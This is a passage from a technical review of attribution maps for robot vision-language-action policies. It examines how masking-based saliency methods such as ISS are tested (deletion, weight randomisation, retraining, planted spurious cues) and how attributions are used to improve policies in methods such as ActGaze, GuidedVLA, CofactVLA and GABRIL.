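Atrey et al. conclude that a saliency map can suggest a hypothesis, but confirming it takes an experiment. This seems right, although their results don't show that the maps were wrong. The Breakout agent may have depended on a gap in the bricks in one place and not in another. In that case the maps were accurate, and the mistake was to generalize from one gap to all gaps. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score, which few people would have suspected, and changing it did hurt the agent, though they couldn't show how the agent used it. The Breakout test is also limited because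 it measured the map again and not where the agent sent the ball.

A researcher can test a VLA's attribution map by using it to predict how the robot will move. If the bowl is bright on the map, this suggests that the policy uses the bowl to find the cup. If so, in the earlier example, moving the bowl 20 centimetres to the left should move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left. The researcher can check this without computing another map.

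### Removing the highest-scoring regions first

Deletion and insertion tests check whether an attribution map ranks the right regions highest. The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues used on photographs, hides the highest-scoring region, then the top two, and so on. For a robot policy, one would plot how far the action moves as more regions are hidden. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the regions in the same order.

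Take the earlier example in which hiding the gripper adds 4 to the squared change in action, hiding the cup adds 2 and hiding the wall adds nothing:

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, cup, wall | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Cup, gripper, wall | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Wall, cup, gripper | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2.7 |

The correct order has the highest average. The test also gives a higher score to a map that ranks a cue highly when that cue has a backup. For example, if the action changes by 4 only when both views of a cup are hidden, a map that ranks the two views first reaches a change of 4 after two removals, while a map that ranks the wall second, between the two views, reaches it after three.

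The deletion test uses only the order of the regions, so it can't detect that random masks gave the inert wall a quarter of the total score. More seriously, the test usually hides regions in the same way as the method that made the map. If a cell ranks highly only because of how the policy reacts to blur, a deletion test with blur will confirm the ranking. Rendering the scene without the object in a simulator would avoid this shared error.

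### Random weights and retraining

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed its saliency maps. A map that barely changes can't be describing what the network learned, and some popular methods failed this test. The same check in the 2021 comparison of perturbation maps for Atari agents showed that the blur maps depended little on the weights of the network's output layer.

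A trained policy and a network with random weights may have similar ISS maps, even though they produce different actions. Blur changes a sharp-edged cup much more than a plain wall, so even an untrained network may react most to the cup. If the two maps were similar, they would mostly show where blur alters the picture. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison, which needs no new data or training. Finding different maps would rule out only this error, because a map can depend heavily on the weights and still highlight the wrong object.

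Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, addressed the objection that hidden regions make images look unnatural. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how much accuracy fell. Several widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

A policy retrained on masked images has seen such images before, so a fall in its accuracy must come from lost information. But the test measures what a network could learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original policy used. Even if the map correctly marks a cup in the front camera image, the retrained policy can use the overhead camera instead and succeed as often as before. It can also infer exactly where the cup was from a cup-shaped grey patch.

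Retraining can lead to the wrong conclusion when a network relies on a spurious cue. In de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example, the network trained without the dashboard drove better. A researcher who expected removing an important region to make driving worse would wrongly conclude that the light should not have been highlighted on the map.

The test also takes a lot of computing time for VLAs. Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 3,600 episodes. At 5.18 seconds per map, one map per episode would take about five hours, but retraining requires a map for every frame.

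### Agreement with people

One test compares the map with the parts of an image that people mark as relevant. It is easy to understand, but it tests the map and the policy together. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* scores attention maps this way, using Soft-IoU, a measure of overlap that is 1 when two maps match exactly. The attention of π0.5 scored 0.170 against expert-labelled masks after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.934 after training that explicitly pushed attention towards masks of the relevant regions.

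The second figure shows that the training achieved its target, but not that the policy's actions now depend on those regions. The overlap was also a poor predictor of when the ordinary policy would fail. In scenes with added distractors, the overlap was almost unchanged at 0.159, while success at making coffee fell from 90% to 58%.

A correct map can also agree poorly with what people mark as important. People asked what matters in a frame of Pong will outline the ball and the paddles. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with hint pixels at the top of the screen, and a correct map for those agents highlights the hint and overlaps with almost none of what people marked. A faulty method that highlights anything that moves would score much better. If researchers choose attribution methods by agreement with people, they will tend to reject the ones that expose spurious cues.

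Once an attribution map has passed some other test, comparing it with human marks can show whether the policy relies on what people think it should. NMR makes the same kind of comparison with labels from a simulator, so a high NMR can mean a bad policy or a bad map.

### Changing the scene

Moving a real or simulated object avoids most of these problems, because the policy still receives an ordinary image and the attribution can be checked against the robot's behaviour. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swaps the positions of objects in LIBERO-Object and records where the gripper first closes. The gripper should close at the requested item's new position if the policy locates the item in the image, and at the old position if the policy has memorized it.

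In each LIBERO-Object task, the requested item is in one of only two fixed places, which may explain how X-VLA could put hidden groceries in the basket. If the exchange moves the item to the other place, the policy may reach there because it learned to do so in other tasks, so the study's stricter criterion doesn't count those cases.

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combine changes that should affect the action with changes that should not. Their GroundFscore uses edits for which the correct response is known. A null edit, such as a decoy object away from the robot's path, should leave the action alone. A causal edit, such as moving the target, should change it by a known amount $\Delta a^*$, which they get by recording an expert in both conditions. If $\Delta a$ is the policy's own change, the two parts are

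$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}\left[\frac{\lVert \Delta a \rVert}{\lVert a^* \rVert}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_{\text{causal}}\left[\frac{\Delta a \cdot \Delta a^*}{\lVert \Delta a^* \rVert^2}\right],$$

where $a^*$ is the expert's action in the unedited scene. $R$ measures how much the policy moves when it shouldn't, and $S$ measures how much of the required change it makes. After limiting both to the range from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues combine them as

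$$\mathrm{GF} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores its cameras has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores 0. A test that used only distractors would give it the maximum score.

Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 in eight ways and counted how often an object near the wrist camera diverted the real robot from its target. The ordinary version had a visual score of 0.28 and was diverted in 68% of trials. The best version had a score of 0.62 and was diverted in 20%. Across all eight versions, the correlation between visual score and diversion rate is −0.99. This overstates how well the score would predict failures in general, because half of the versions were trained on inserted distractors much like those in the null edits.

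GroundFscore assesses policies, but its edits could also help check an attribution map. If a decoy changes the policy's action, a correct map of that scene should highlight the decoy. Liu and colleagues made the visual edits with image-editing software, so a researcher would also have to check that the policy wasn't reacting to traces of the editing.

### The tests that ISS passed

Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with attention and token norm in two tests on π0.5. In the first, they added noise to the nuisance regions and measured how similar the maps were before and after. In the second, they altered the nuisance regions of 1,000 episodes in three ways (adding a texture, warping the image, and blurring random patches) and correlated the change in the map with the change in the action.

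| | ISS | Attention | Token norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: similarity of the maps | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| Noise: squared change in action | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Correlation, first alteration | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Correlation, second alteration | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, third alteration | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

(The paper lists the alterations in two different orders. The first row is probably warping, because ISS's correlation for warping on unseen tasks was 0.79.)

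ISS has the highest correlation in all three cases, and its maps were very stable under noise, but neither result shows that the maps highlight the right regions. Both tests treat each map as a list of scores and measure the similarity of two maps by their cosine. Scrambling the cells of both maps in the same way doesn't change the cosine. A version of ISS that always gave the cup's score to the wall and the wall's score to the gripper would therefore get the same results.

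The noise test is also easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues first added noise to the whole image and kept the 200 episodes, about 5%, in which the action changed least. The test is meant to check that the map stays steady when the policy does, so a map that is the same for every image would score a perfect 1. Token norm was more stable than ISS. Zhang and colleagues rank ISS first because the action changed less in its row of results (0.002 versus 0.011), but the choice of map can't affect what the robot does. That difference must come from something else, such as different noise.

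The cosine is also very forgiving of the constant that random masks add to every cell. In the earlier case with a keep probability of 0.3, the only cell that mattered scored 1 and the other 48 scored 0.7. If noise makes the policy switch to a completely different cell, the similarity between the two maps is

$$\frac{2(1)(0.7) + 47(0.7)^2}{1 + 48(0.7)^2} = 0.996.$$

This similarity is slightly higher than the published 0.995, even though the policy now relies on something else entirely. If 0.3 is the chance of hiding a cell, the similarity is 0.91. Subtracting the average change from the scores before computing the similarity would make the test much stricter.

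### Why the comparison favours ISS

The correlation test compares changes in a map with changes in the action, and ISS builds its map from actions. Let $a$ be the action on the original image and $a + d$ the action after the wall has been altered. Suppose the masks hide so much that the masked action $b$ is the same in both cases. The squared change that enters the scores then goes from $\lVert b-a\rVert^2$ to

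$$\lVert b-(a+d)\rVert^2 = \lVert b-a\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2 - 2\,d\cdot(b-a).$$

The $\lVert d\rVert^2$ on the right is the change in action that the test correlates with the map, and it is part of every cell's score. The two will therefore be somewhat correlated whether or not the map highlights the wall.

The random-patch alteration is even closer to ISS. It uses the same 7×7 grid, blur and probability of 0.3, so it causes the same kind of change in action that ISS averages. The published formula also doesn't restrict these patches to nuisance regions.

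Attention lacks the advantage of this built-in correlation, and Zhang and colleagues used a weak version of attention as their baseline. They took the weights from π0.5's image encoder, before the network combines the image with the instruction, so the attention map is the same whether the instruction asks for the cup or the bowl. Attention from the action positions, which Shi and colleagues measured, would be a fairer baseline. A simpler masking method, such as hiding one cell at a time, would also be fairer because it would share the built-in correlation.

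The smallest-change rule by which Zhang and colleagues chose 100 masks and $p = 0.3$ doesn't test accuracy either. It favours masks that hide little, but estimating a cue's effect requires enough masks that hide it and enough that don't. If everything else adds random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the hidden-minus-visible difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(1-p)} + \frac{1}{Np}}.$$

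With 100 masks, the standard error is $0.20\sigma$ at $p = 0.5$ and $0.33\sigma$ at $p = 0.9$. Choosing $p$ to minimise the change in action would favour 0.9, the less accurate setting.

### Policies trained to follow the wrong cue

A test of an attribution map is most convincing when the researcher already knows what the policy relies on. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sets up such a test for image classifiers by adding a patch to training photographs of dogs and then to test photographs of ships. If the network mistakes the ships for dogs, it is relying on the patch, and this check does not require a map. The study then measures how much of the top 10% of each map falls inside the patch, and this share rises as the patch becomes more common in training.

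Robot policies for such a test already exist. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately linked the camera's viewpoint to the task. In their demonstrations, the robot fetched one object when the camera was at position A and another when the camera was at position B. They then tested the crossed combinations, such as position A with the second object. They ran the experiment in LIBERO with three policies, including π0, and on a real arm with π0.

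On the real arm, π0 often ignored the instruction and did the task that went with the viewpoint. It succeeded in 20% of crossed attempts and had a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no reliance on the viewpoint. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. Generating extra viewpoints with software gave a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success. These three policies rely on the same cue to different, known degrees, so they can be used to test whether an attribution is correct.

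Moving the camera changes every part of the image, so there is no correct region for an attribution map to highlight. Xing and colleagues say that their work doesn't identify which cues policies pick up from large, mixed datasets, and they call for tools that could.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) extended the viewpoint experiment to more VLAs and planted cues that, unlike viewpoint, have a location in the image. In a simulated block-placing task, the background was brown when the block went left and white when it went right. On a real two-armed robot, a purple cup went left and a green one went right. In a second version of the cup task, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. SmolVLA is a small open VLA, and SmolVLA-V1 is the same design with an older vision-language network.

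| Planted cue | Policy | Success, cue as in training | Success, cue crossed | Followed the cue when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Viewpoint | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background colour | π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Background colour | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

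The π0.5 rows clearly show a policy relying on a spurious cue, since it looks competent until the cue changes and then follows the cue every time. SmolVLA also almost always fails when the cue is crossed, but it never attempts the task that goes with the cue. A low success rate after a change of scene therefore doesn't prove that the policy was following the cue.

Gerigk and colleagues used these policies to check measures taken inside the network. One of them, the action margin, measures whether the network's internal representation of the action in a crossed scene is closer to the average for the instructed task or to the average for the task that goes with the cue. Over 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, ranking the policies by this margin gave much the same order as ranking them by behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

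Language share, another measure, estimates how much the instruction rather than the visual cue steers the policy's representation, but it predicted behavior poorly. When Gerigk and colleagues trained the policies to pay less attention to the image, language share rose above 90% in every model. Yet π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed attempts and π0.5 in 79%. Without a planted cue, the high language share would have suggested that the policies now followed the instruction.

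### A planted-cue test for masking

A direct test of ISS or any other masking method could use the same approach with a smaller cue. For example, a simulated robot might have to put a block on the left or right mat, with a small card at the edge of the table that is blue in demonstrations where the block goes left and red in those where it goes right.

1. Train copies of one policy in which the card's colour matches the task in 100%, 90% or 50% of the demonstrations. At 50% it carries no information. Use several random seeds, because reliance can vary a lot between them. SmolVLA-V1 followed the viewpoint in 45% of crossed attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points over three seeds.
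2. Measure each copy's real reliance without masks. Swap the card's colour in the simulator, keep everything else and the policy's noise the same, and record how far the action moves. Then run crossed rollouts and count how often the robot follows the card.
3. Compute the maps with identical settings for every copy, and do the same for attention and for hiding one cell at a time.
4. Check whether the card's cells rank near the top in the copies that follow it and no higher than bare table in the copies that don't. The card's score should also put the copies in the same order as the colour swap does.

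The 50% copies matter as much as the others because they help identify methods that highlight any small bright object. Such a method would find the card in the 100% copies and look successful, but it would also highlight the card in the 50% copies, which ignore it.

The test should include scenes with each card colour, because hiding a card can have a different effect from swapping its colour. Suppose the policy goes right when it sees a red card and left when it sees a blue card or no card. Hiding a blue card then changes nothing, so maps from blue-card scenes would miss the cue, although maps from red-card scenes would show it clearly. Blur may also leave a card's colour visible, so it is worth repeating the maps with other ways of filling the masked region.

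The towel in Gerigk and colleagues' demonstrations is a harder version of the same problem. In half of the demonstrations the cue is the towel's absence, which a mask can't hide. Blurring the bare table barely changes the image, so the map would show no importance in the place where adding a towel would change what the robot does.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a planted-cue test of a masking method on a VLA. Gerigk and colleagues' policies would be a good place to start because their behaviour is already known. In the crossed trials, the cup's colour and the towel seem to have changed together, so the success rates can't show which cue SmolVLA-V1 was following. Changing one cue at a time would show which it was, and masking maps made beforehand could then be checked against that result.

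## Using attributions to improve policies

Suppose masking shows that a policy depends on a patch of wall. An engineer could paint over that patch in the camera image, or train the policy to ignore it, and the robot should then fail less often. Checking whether the success rate rises also looks like a convenient way to test the attribution map, because it needs no planted cue.

But an improvement is only indirect evidence that the map was right. Painting a towel out of the image might help by making a cluttered scene look more like the training images, even if the policy never used the towel in particular. A correct map can also fail to help, for example if the painting leaves a smear where the robot has to grasp. A good control would apply the same repair with a wrong map, such as one from another scene, and check whether the benefit disappears.

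### Painting out distractors while the robot runs

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, edit the camera image before the policy receives it and leave the policy itself unchanged. Their method has three steps:

1. At the start of an attempt, the general-purpose model GPT-4o looks at the scene and lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model outlines them.
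2. The software blurs each listed object in turn, or adds noise to each listed background area, and measures how far the policy's predicted hand movements shift on average.
3. If the shift is at least 2 millimetres for an object or 1 millimetre for a background area, the software edits that region. It removes objects by inpainting. It gives backgrounds a random neutral colour, and tries others until the policy's reaction falls below the threshold.

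GPT-4o identifies which parts of the input the policy should ignore, and masking shows which of them still affect its actions. Both steps are needed because masking alone can't distinguish a useful cue from a spurious one.

They first tested the method on Octo, an open policy with 93 million parameters, by having it put a carrot on a yellow plate in a toy kitchen. Octo succeeded in 67% of attempts in the clean kitchen, but its success rate fell by about 40 percentage points when they added an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut. Editing only the regions that the blur test flagged restored the original success rate. Neither removing every irrelevant object nor choosing regions with GradCAM, which here combined Octo's attention weights with gradients, did so. Each condition had 30 trials.

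So it mattered which objects the software removed. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training data contained plenty of clutter, so an image with every distractor inpainted was less familiar to it than one with a few left in. If so, selective editing might have done better partly because it edited less. In one illustrated trial, the method removed the towel, the orange and the donut and left the knife and the cup. Removing three objects at random would have shown how much the choice of objects contributed. Hancock and colleagues also kept the distractors in the same places throughout and moved the carrot by only 1 to 3 centimetres, so the 30 trials tested much the same edit repeatedly.

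Random noise may also inflate the blur test's scores. The test compares five of Octo's action chunks from the original image with five from the blurred one. Octo, like π0.5, starts from random noise, so the scores would be too high if the noise wasn't matched between the two sets. The threshold may filter out some of this inflation, but the researchers lowered it from 5 millimetres to 2 after a few trial runs on their own robot, so it may not suit another policy or kitchen.

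The blur test added little with OpenVLA, which has no such randomness. Distractors lowered OpenVLA's success at putting an eggplant in a pot from 100% to 60%. Selective editing and removing everything both recovered 20 to 25 percentage points. GPT-4o often overlooked the metal lids on the stove, which probably limited both versions.

The GPT-4o query took under three seconds and cost less than a cent. The remaining steps took about two seconds with Octo, which otherwise produces 13 predictions a second. Hancock and colleagues therefore ran the query and the blur test only once per attempt, and found that repeating the blur test at every step didn't help. Running them once is reasonable in a kitchen where only the robot moves, but if a person were reaching across the counter, the list from the first frame would soon be out of date.

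Hiding real objects from a robot is also risky. The distractors in these experiments were never in the arm's way. If GPT-4o listed a bowl between the gripper and the carrot as a distractor, the software could erase it from the image, and the policy would lack the information needed to steer around it.

### ActGaze: turning masking into a training target

In ActGaze, Zhu and colleagues change the policy instead of the image. They first fine-tune π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of a task until its action loss on validation data falls below 0.002, then freeze it.

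The second stage hides parts of the images, either by masking a whole camera view or by blurring a block of four patches on a 16×16 grid, and measures how much the action loss rises. To save time, each training step tries only two blocks per camera. The rises for the two blocks are converted to shares $q$ that add up to 1, and the rises for whole cameras are converted to weights $w$. For example, if blurring the rim of a hole raises the loss by 0.03 and blurring a piece of table raises it by 0.01, dividing each rise by their sum would give shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

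A small network, the gaze predictor, receives the unaltered images and learns to reproduce these shares by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{gaze} = -\sum_{v} w_v \sum_{k} q_{v,k} \log \hat q_{v,k},$$

where $v$ runs over cameras, $k$ over the two blocks, and $\hat q$ is the predictor's guess. Over many steps it learns a complete map, although nobody ever blurs every block of one image.

The third stage freezes the predictor and trains the policy again with

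$$\mathcal{L}_{refine} = \mathcal{L}_{act} + \lambda\,\lVert \alpha - \hat g \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the policy's attention from the action to the image patches, $\hat g$ is the predicted map, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls $\alpha$ towards $\hat g$. All the masking happens during training, so it adds no delay when the robot runs.

The four test tasks were pushing a straw into a cup, inserting the tight-fitting hose, joining two LEGO bricks and plugging a 24-pin connector into a computer motherboard. Each success rate in the table comes from 50 attempts on a real robot. The last three columns give the share of each map that falls inside boxes that people drew around the parts that matter at that moment.

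| Task | Success, π0.5 | Success, ActGaze | π0.5's attention in boxes | Gaze predictor in boxes | Refined attention in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw | 74% | 88% | 14.0% | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| Hose | 68% | 92% | 12.0% | 33.4% | 30.7% |
| LEGO | 88% | 96% | 21.2% | 46.7% | 38.0% |
| Connector | 78% | 90% | 17.9% | 38.7% | 36.9% |
| Average | 77.0% | 91.5% | 16.3% | 40.3% | 35.7% |

The average gain of 14.5 points is about four times its standard error, so random variation in the trials doesn't explain it. Variation between training runs might explain part of it, since Zhu and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The base policy had a comparable number of training steps, so extra training isn't the main reason for the gain.

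The gaze predictor's 40.3% comes from the responses of the same frozen policy whose attention scored 16.3%. The original π0.5 therefore seems to have depended on the right places considerably more than its attention score indicated. If so, ActGaze mostly strengthens a dependence the policy already had.

The hose task improved most, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the original policy was distracted by reflections from a metal plate around the opening. They could have checked this by masking the reflections before and after refinement. Adding extra LEGO pieces to the table lowered π0.5 from 18 successes in 20 to 13 and ActGaze from 19 to 15. These drops are similar, so the test gives little evidence that ActGaze is more resistant to distractors. Under a strong lamp, each policy succeeded 11 times.

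### How much of the gain comes from masking?

Zhu and colleagues tested two reduced versions of ActGaze on the straw and LEGO tasks. The full method had a success rate of 92.5%. The rate fell to 37.5% without the masking signal, and to 62.5% when they trained the gaze predictor and the policy together from the start.

Both reduced versions appear to have made the policy worse than the original π0.5, which succeeded in 81% of attempts on the same two tasks in the main experiment. The 55-point difference in success therefore probably overstates how much masking improves on π0.5. The first version did worse because, without masking, the gaze predictor learned an almost uniform map, and the third stage then trained the policy to spread its attention evenly over the whole picture. The experiment shows that a bad target does harm, but not how much of the gain over π0.5 needs a target from masking,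 because any reasonably concentrated map might have helped.

A better test would use maps from other frames of the same task, which are just as concentrated but mark the wrong place. If they helped nearly as much as the correct maps, the benefit would come from narrower attention. A fixed box around each gripper would also be a useful comparison, since it requires no masking and often covers the parts that have to fit together.

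Zhu and colleagues compared ActGaze with two methods that use boxes from an object detector. On the hose and connector tasks, the two methods succeeded in 55.0% and 62.5% of attempts, and ActGaze in 87.5%. Neither box method seems to have improved on plain π0.5, which succeeded in 73% of attempts at those tasks in a different session. One method has the policy write out the box's coordinates before acting, and the other has it reconstruct the picture inside the box. Neither aligns attention with the box, so the comparison changes the training method as well as the source of the target.

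Repeating the last two stages on the LEGO task raised success from 78% to 90% in the first round, but only to 92% after four. (The 78% is lower than the 88% and 90% from other sessions of the same task, so the size of the first jump is uncertain.) The second round's gaze predictor learns from the refined policy's responses to masking, so it should show whether refinement changed what the policy depends on. Zhu and colleagues report only marginal gains in the box scores after the first round. Refinement thus seems to have shifted the policy's attention a lot but barely changed its dependence on the marked regions, although the coarse blocks may also limit how high the score can go.

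### When the starting policy relies on the bowl

ActGaze takes its training target from the policy's own responses. If those responses reflect a spurious cue, training can reinforce it.

In the earlier example, a bowl always stands beside the cup, and the policy moves to the average of the positions the two objects suggest. Suppose that in one demonstration both objects are 10 centimetres to the right of their usual places, and that the policy treats a blurred object as if it were in its usual place. Blurring either object sends the gripper 5 centimetres to the right instead of 10, for a squared error of 25. The two objects therefore get equal shares, and the third stage trains the policy to attend to both equally. If the policy used only the bowl, the squared error would be 0 with the cup blurred and 100 with the bowl blurred, so the target would put all the attention on the bowl.

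The mistake doesn't show up in the rise in loss because ActGaze computes it on demonstrations, in which following the bowl always leads to the correct action. In a demonstration with the bowl moved, blurring the bowl could lower the loss, and the target would shift away from it. But with enough demonstrations like that, ordinary training would weaken the policy's reliance on the bowl anyway.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the initial policy's biases may persist through every round of refinement. The method should work best when a policy already relies mostly on the right evidence but doesn't focus on it enough, which may well describe π0.5 on these four tasks. It is a poor choice for a policy already suspected of relying on an irrelevant cue, such as a shadow.

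ActGaze also hides only one block or one camera at a time, so its target underrates anything that another view also shows.

### Taking the target from another network

A training target can also come from outside the policy. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, use interventions to diagnose a problem but not in the training used to correct it. The world action model they studied on a humanoid robot sometimes predicted a plausible video of the task but still moved the hand to the wrong place.

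In one study, researchers replaced the video network's internal features, one location at a time, with the average feature or zeros and measured how much the action changed. In one example, the most influential location was a person standing in the background. The researchers then trained the model with an added objective, AGRA, which pulls its features towards those of DINOv2, a separate vision network whose features group objects and surfaces more cleanly. Success on familiar objects, measured over 50 attempts, rose from 34% to 80%. In three kinds of unfamiliar situation, it rose by 27 to 32 percentage points.

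To check the diagnosis, Qiu and colleagues measured how much the action changed when they disturbed the features where the hand meets the object, then divided this by the change when they disturbed a sample of background features. A higher ratio means the model depends more on the point of contact.

| Replacement | Before AGRA | After AGRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average feature | 8.41 | 10.31 |
| Zeros | 1.95 | 2.82 |
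| Shuffled features | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Features from the rest of the image | 8.36 | 10.19 |

The ratio rose every time, as predicted. But when average features replaced the masked parts of the image, the original model already reacted more than eight times as strongly to the contact area as to the background, so its reaction to the person in the background can't be typical. The ratio then rose by 23%, while the success rate more than doubled. DINOv2's features may have helped mainly by making objects easier to locate, which would improve grasping even for a model that had never been distracted. The size of the ratio also depends far more on what replaces the masked parts than on the training.

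AGRA's target comes from DINOv2, so AGRA can't reproduce a policy's flaws as ActGaze can. But it also gives the policy no signal about what to ignore, since DINOv2 represents the bowl as clearly as the cup.

### Telling the policy which object matters

In *GuidedVLA* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues do specify what matters. They state that the part of a VLA that generates actions often relies on background textures. They support this with attention maps, which may not reflect what influences the actions.

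They add specialized attention heads to π0, where a head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The object head learns to attend to the object to grasp or the place to put it. A vision-language model and a segmentation model draw the masks for this, and a person checks them. Preparing 50 episodes this way took about 4 minutes, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand. A second head learns to recognize the current stage of the task, and a third reads features from a depth-estimation network.

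The separate heads make it possible to see which kind of help works against which kind of change. These are success rates on LIBERO-Plus, the altered version of LIBERO from Fei and colleagues:

| Change to the test | π0 | Object head | Stage head | Depth head | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 82.8% | 86.9% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| Lighting | 86.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 94.6% |
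| Object layout | 69.6% | 77.4% | 76.3% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
| All seven kinds | 68.2% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 75.4% |

Overall, the three heads help about equally, so most of the improvement isn't specific to looking at the right object. In the background row, however, only the object head helps much on its own, as one would expect if π0 had been relying on the background. This is better evidence than an average over all conditions, but it is still indirect.

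The gains on the real robot were less specific to any one condition. The full method raised success by 20 points in ordinary scenes, 23 with distracting objects and 22 under changed lighting, so it seems to have made the robot better at the tasks in general.

### Hiding the instruction

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than ISS, masks the instruction and leaves the image unchanged to test what the policy would do in the same scene without an instruction. A policy that always grabs the most prominent object would do so with or without the instruction.

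At each of π0.5's denoising steps, CofactVLA computes the direction towards an action twice, with the instruction ($v_c$) and without it ($v_u$). It splits $v_c$ into a part that lies along $v_u$ and a part $v_\perp$ at right angles to it, and then uses

$$v_{new} = v_c + \gamma\, v_\perp ,$$

with $\gamma = 2$. For example, if $v_u$ points straight ahead and $v_c$ is 3 units ahead and 1 to the left, the result is 3 ahead and 3 to the left. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe this as eradicating the visual bias, but the forward part is still there in full. The method makes the instruction's contribution three times as large. A second component finds directions in which the network's internal features vary more without the instruction than with it, and shrinks the features by 15% along those directions.

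On a real robot arm, average success over four tasks rose from 71.0% to 90.8%, and in unfamiliar scenes from 23.5% to 75.8%. The gains are large and clear, given 100 attempts per task. Success at picking out a red cube among distractors rose from 31% to 88%, which fits the idea that the original policy used the instruction too little.

The method also succeeded with an unfamiliar tablecloth where π0.5 failed, but the reason is less clear. If a pattern disturbs the arm equally with and without the instruction, the disturbance lies along $v_u$ and the first component doesn't remove it. Likewise, in the cup and bowl example, the first component doesn't correct a policy that heads for the wrong spot both with and without the instruction "pick up the cup". The second component may correct these errors, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested the two components separately only on LIBERO, where the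 success rate was already 97.0% without the method and reached 98.5% with the full method.

Their LIBERO-Plus comparison is also inconclusive. CofactVLA scored 69.1%, well above the 53.6% they list for π0, but they built it on π0.5, which isn't in their table. Jia and colleagues list π0 at 68.2% on the same benchmark, which would reduce the gap to 0.9 points.

### Learning from where people look

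A person's gaze is another target that doesn't depend on the policy's responses. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in a simulator for 71 minutes. They turned each recording into a map with a soft spot around the point of gaze and fainter, wider spots where the person had just looked and was about to look. Training penalizes differences between this map and the activity in the policy's image encoder. After training, the policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

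Some of the Atari tests included the indicator of the previous action that de Haan and colleagues had used to confuse their policies. A player has no reason to look at the indicator, so the gaze map gives it no weight, however well it predicts the next move. Similarly, someone picking up a cup will usually look at the cup. Their gaze can then show that the cup matters rather than the bowl when the actions fit both, whereas ActGaze would copy the ambiguity in the actions.

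Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GABRIL's gain over plain imitation was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in driving. These percentages compare gains, not success rates, so if the next best method gained 10 points in Atari, GABRIL would gain about 28. None of the experiments used a robot arm.

The method assumes that changing an irrelevant feature wouldn't change where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, such features don't affect a policy if the gaze map determines everything its image encoder represents. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice, because people get distracted and a policy needs more information than where someone was looking. A driver may also use the edge of the road without looking straight at it, so training on gaze could suppress a useful cue.

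Gaze data is harder to use with robot arms than with video games. A game player looks at the same images the policy receives, but a person steering an arm often watches the real table, so researchers have to convert the gaze into a position in each camera's image. The wrist camera may show the contact point from an angle the person never sees.

Gaze could supply the training target, and masking could check the result. After training a policy on gaze, a researcher could blur the bowl and the cup separately in scenes where the two are apart. If blurring the bowl still changes the action, the policy has learned to highlight the cup while still relying on the bowl.
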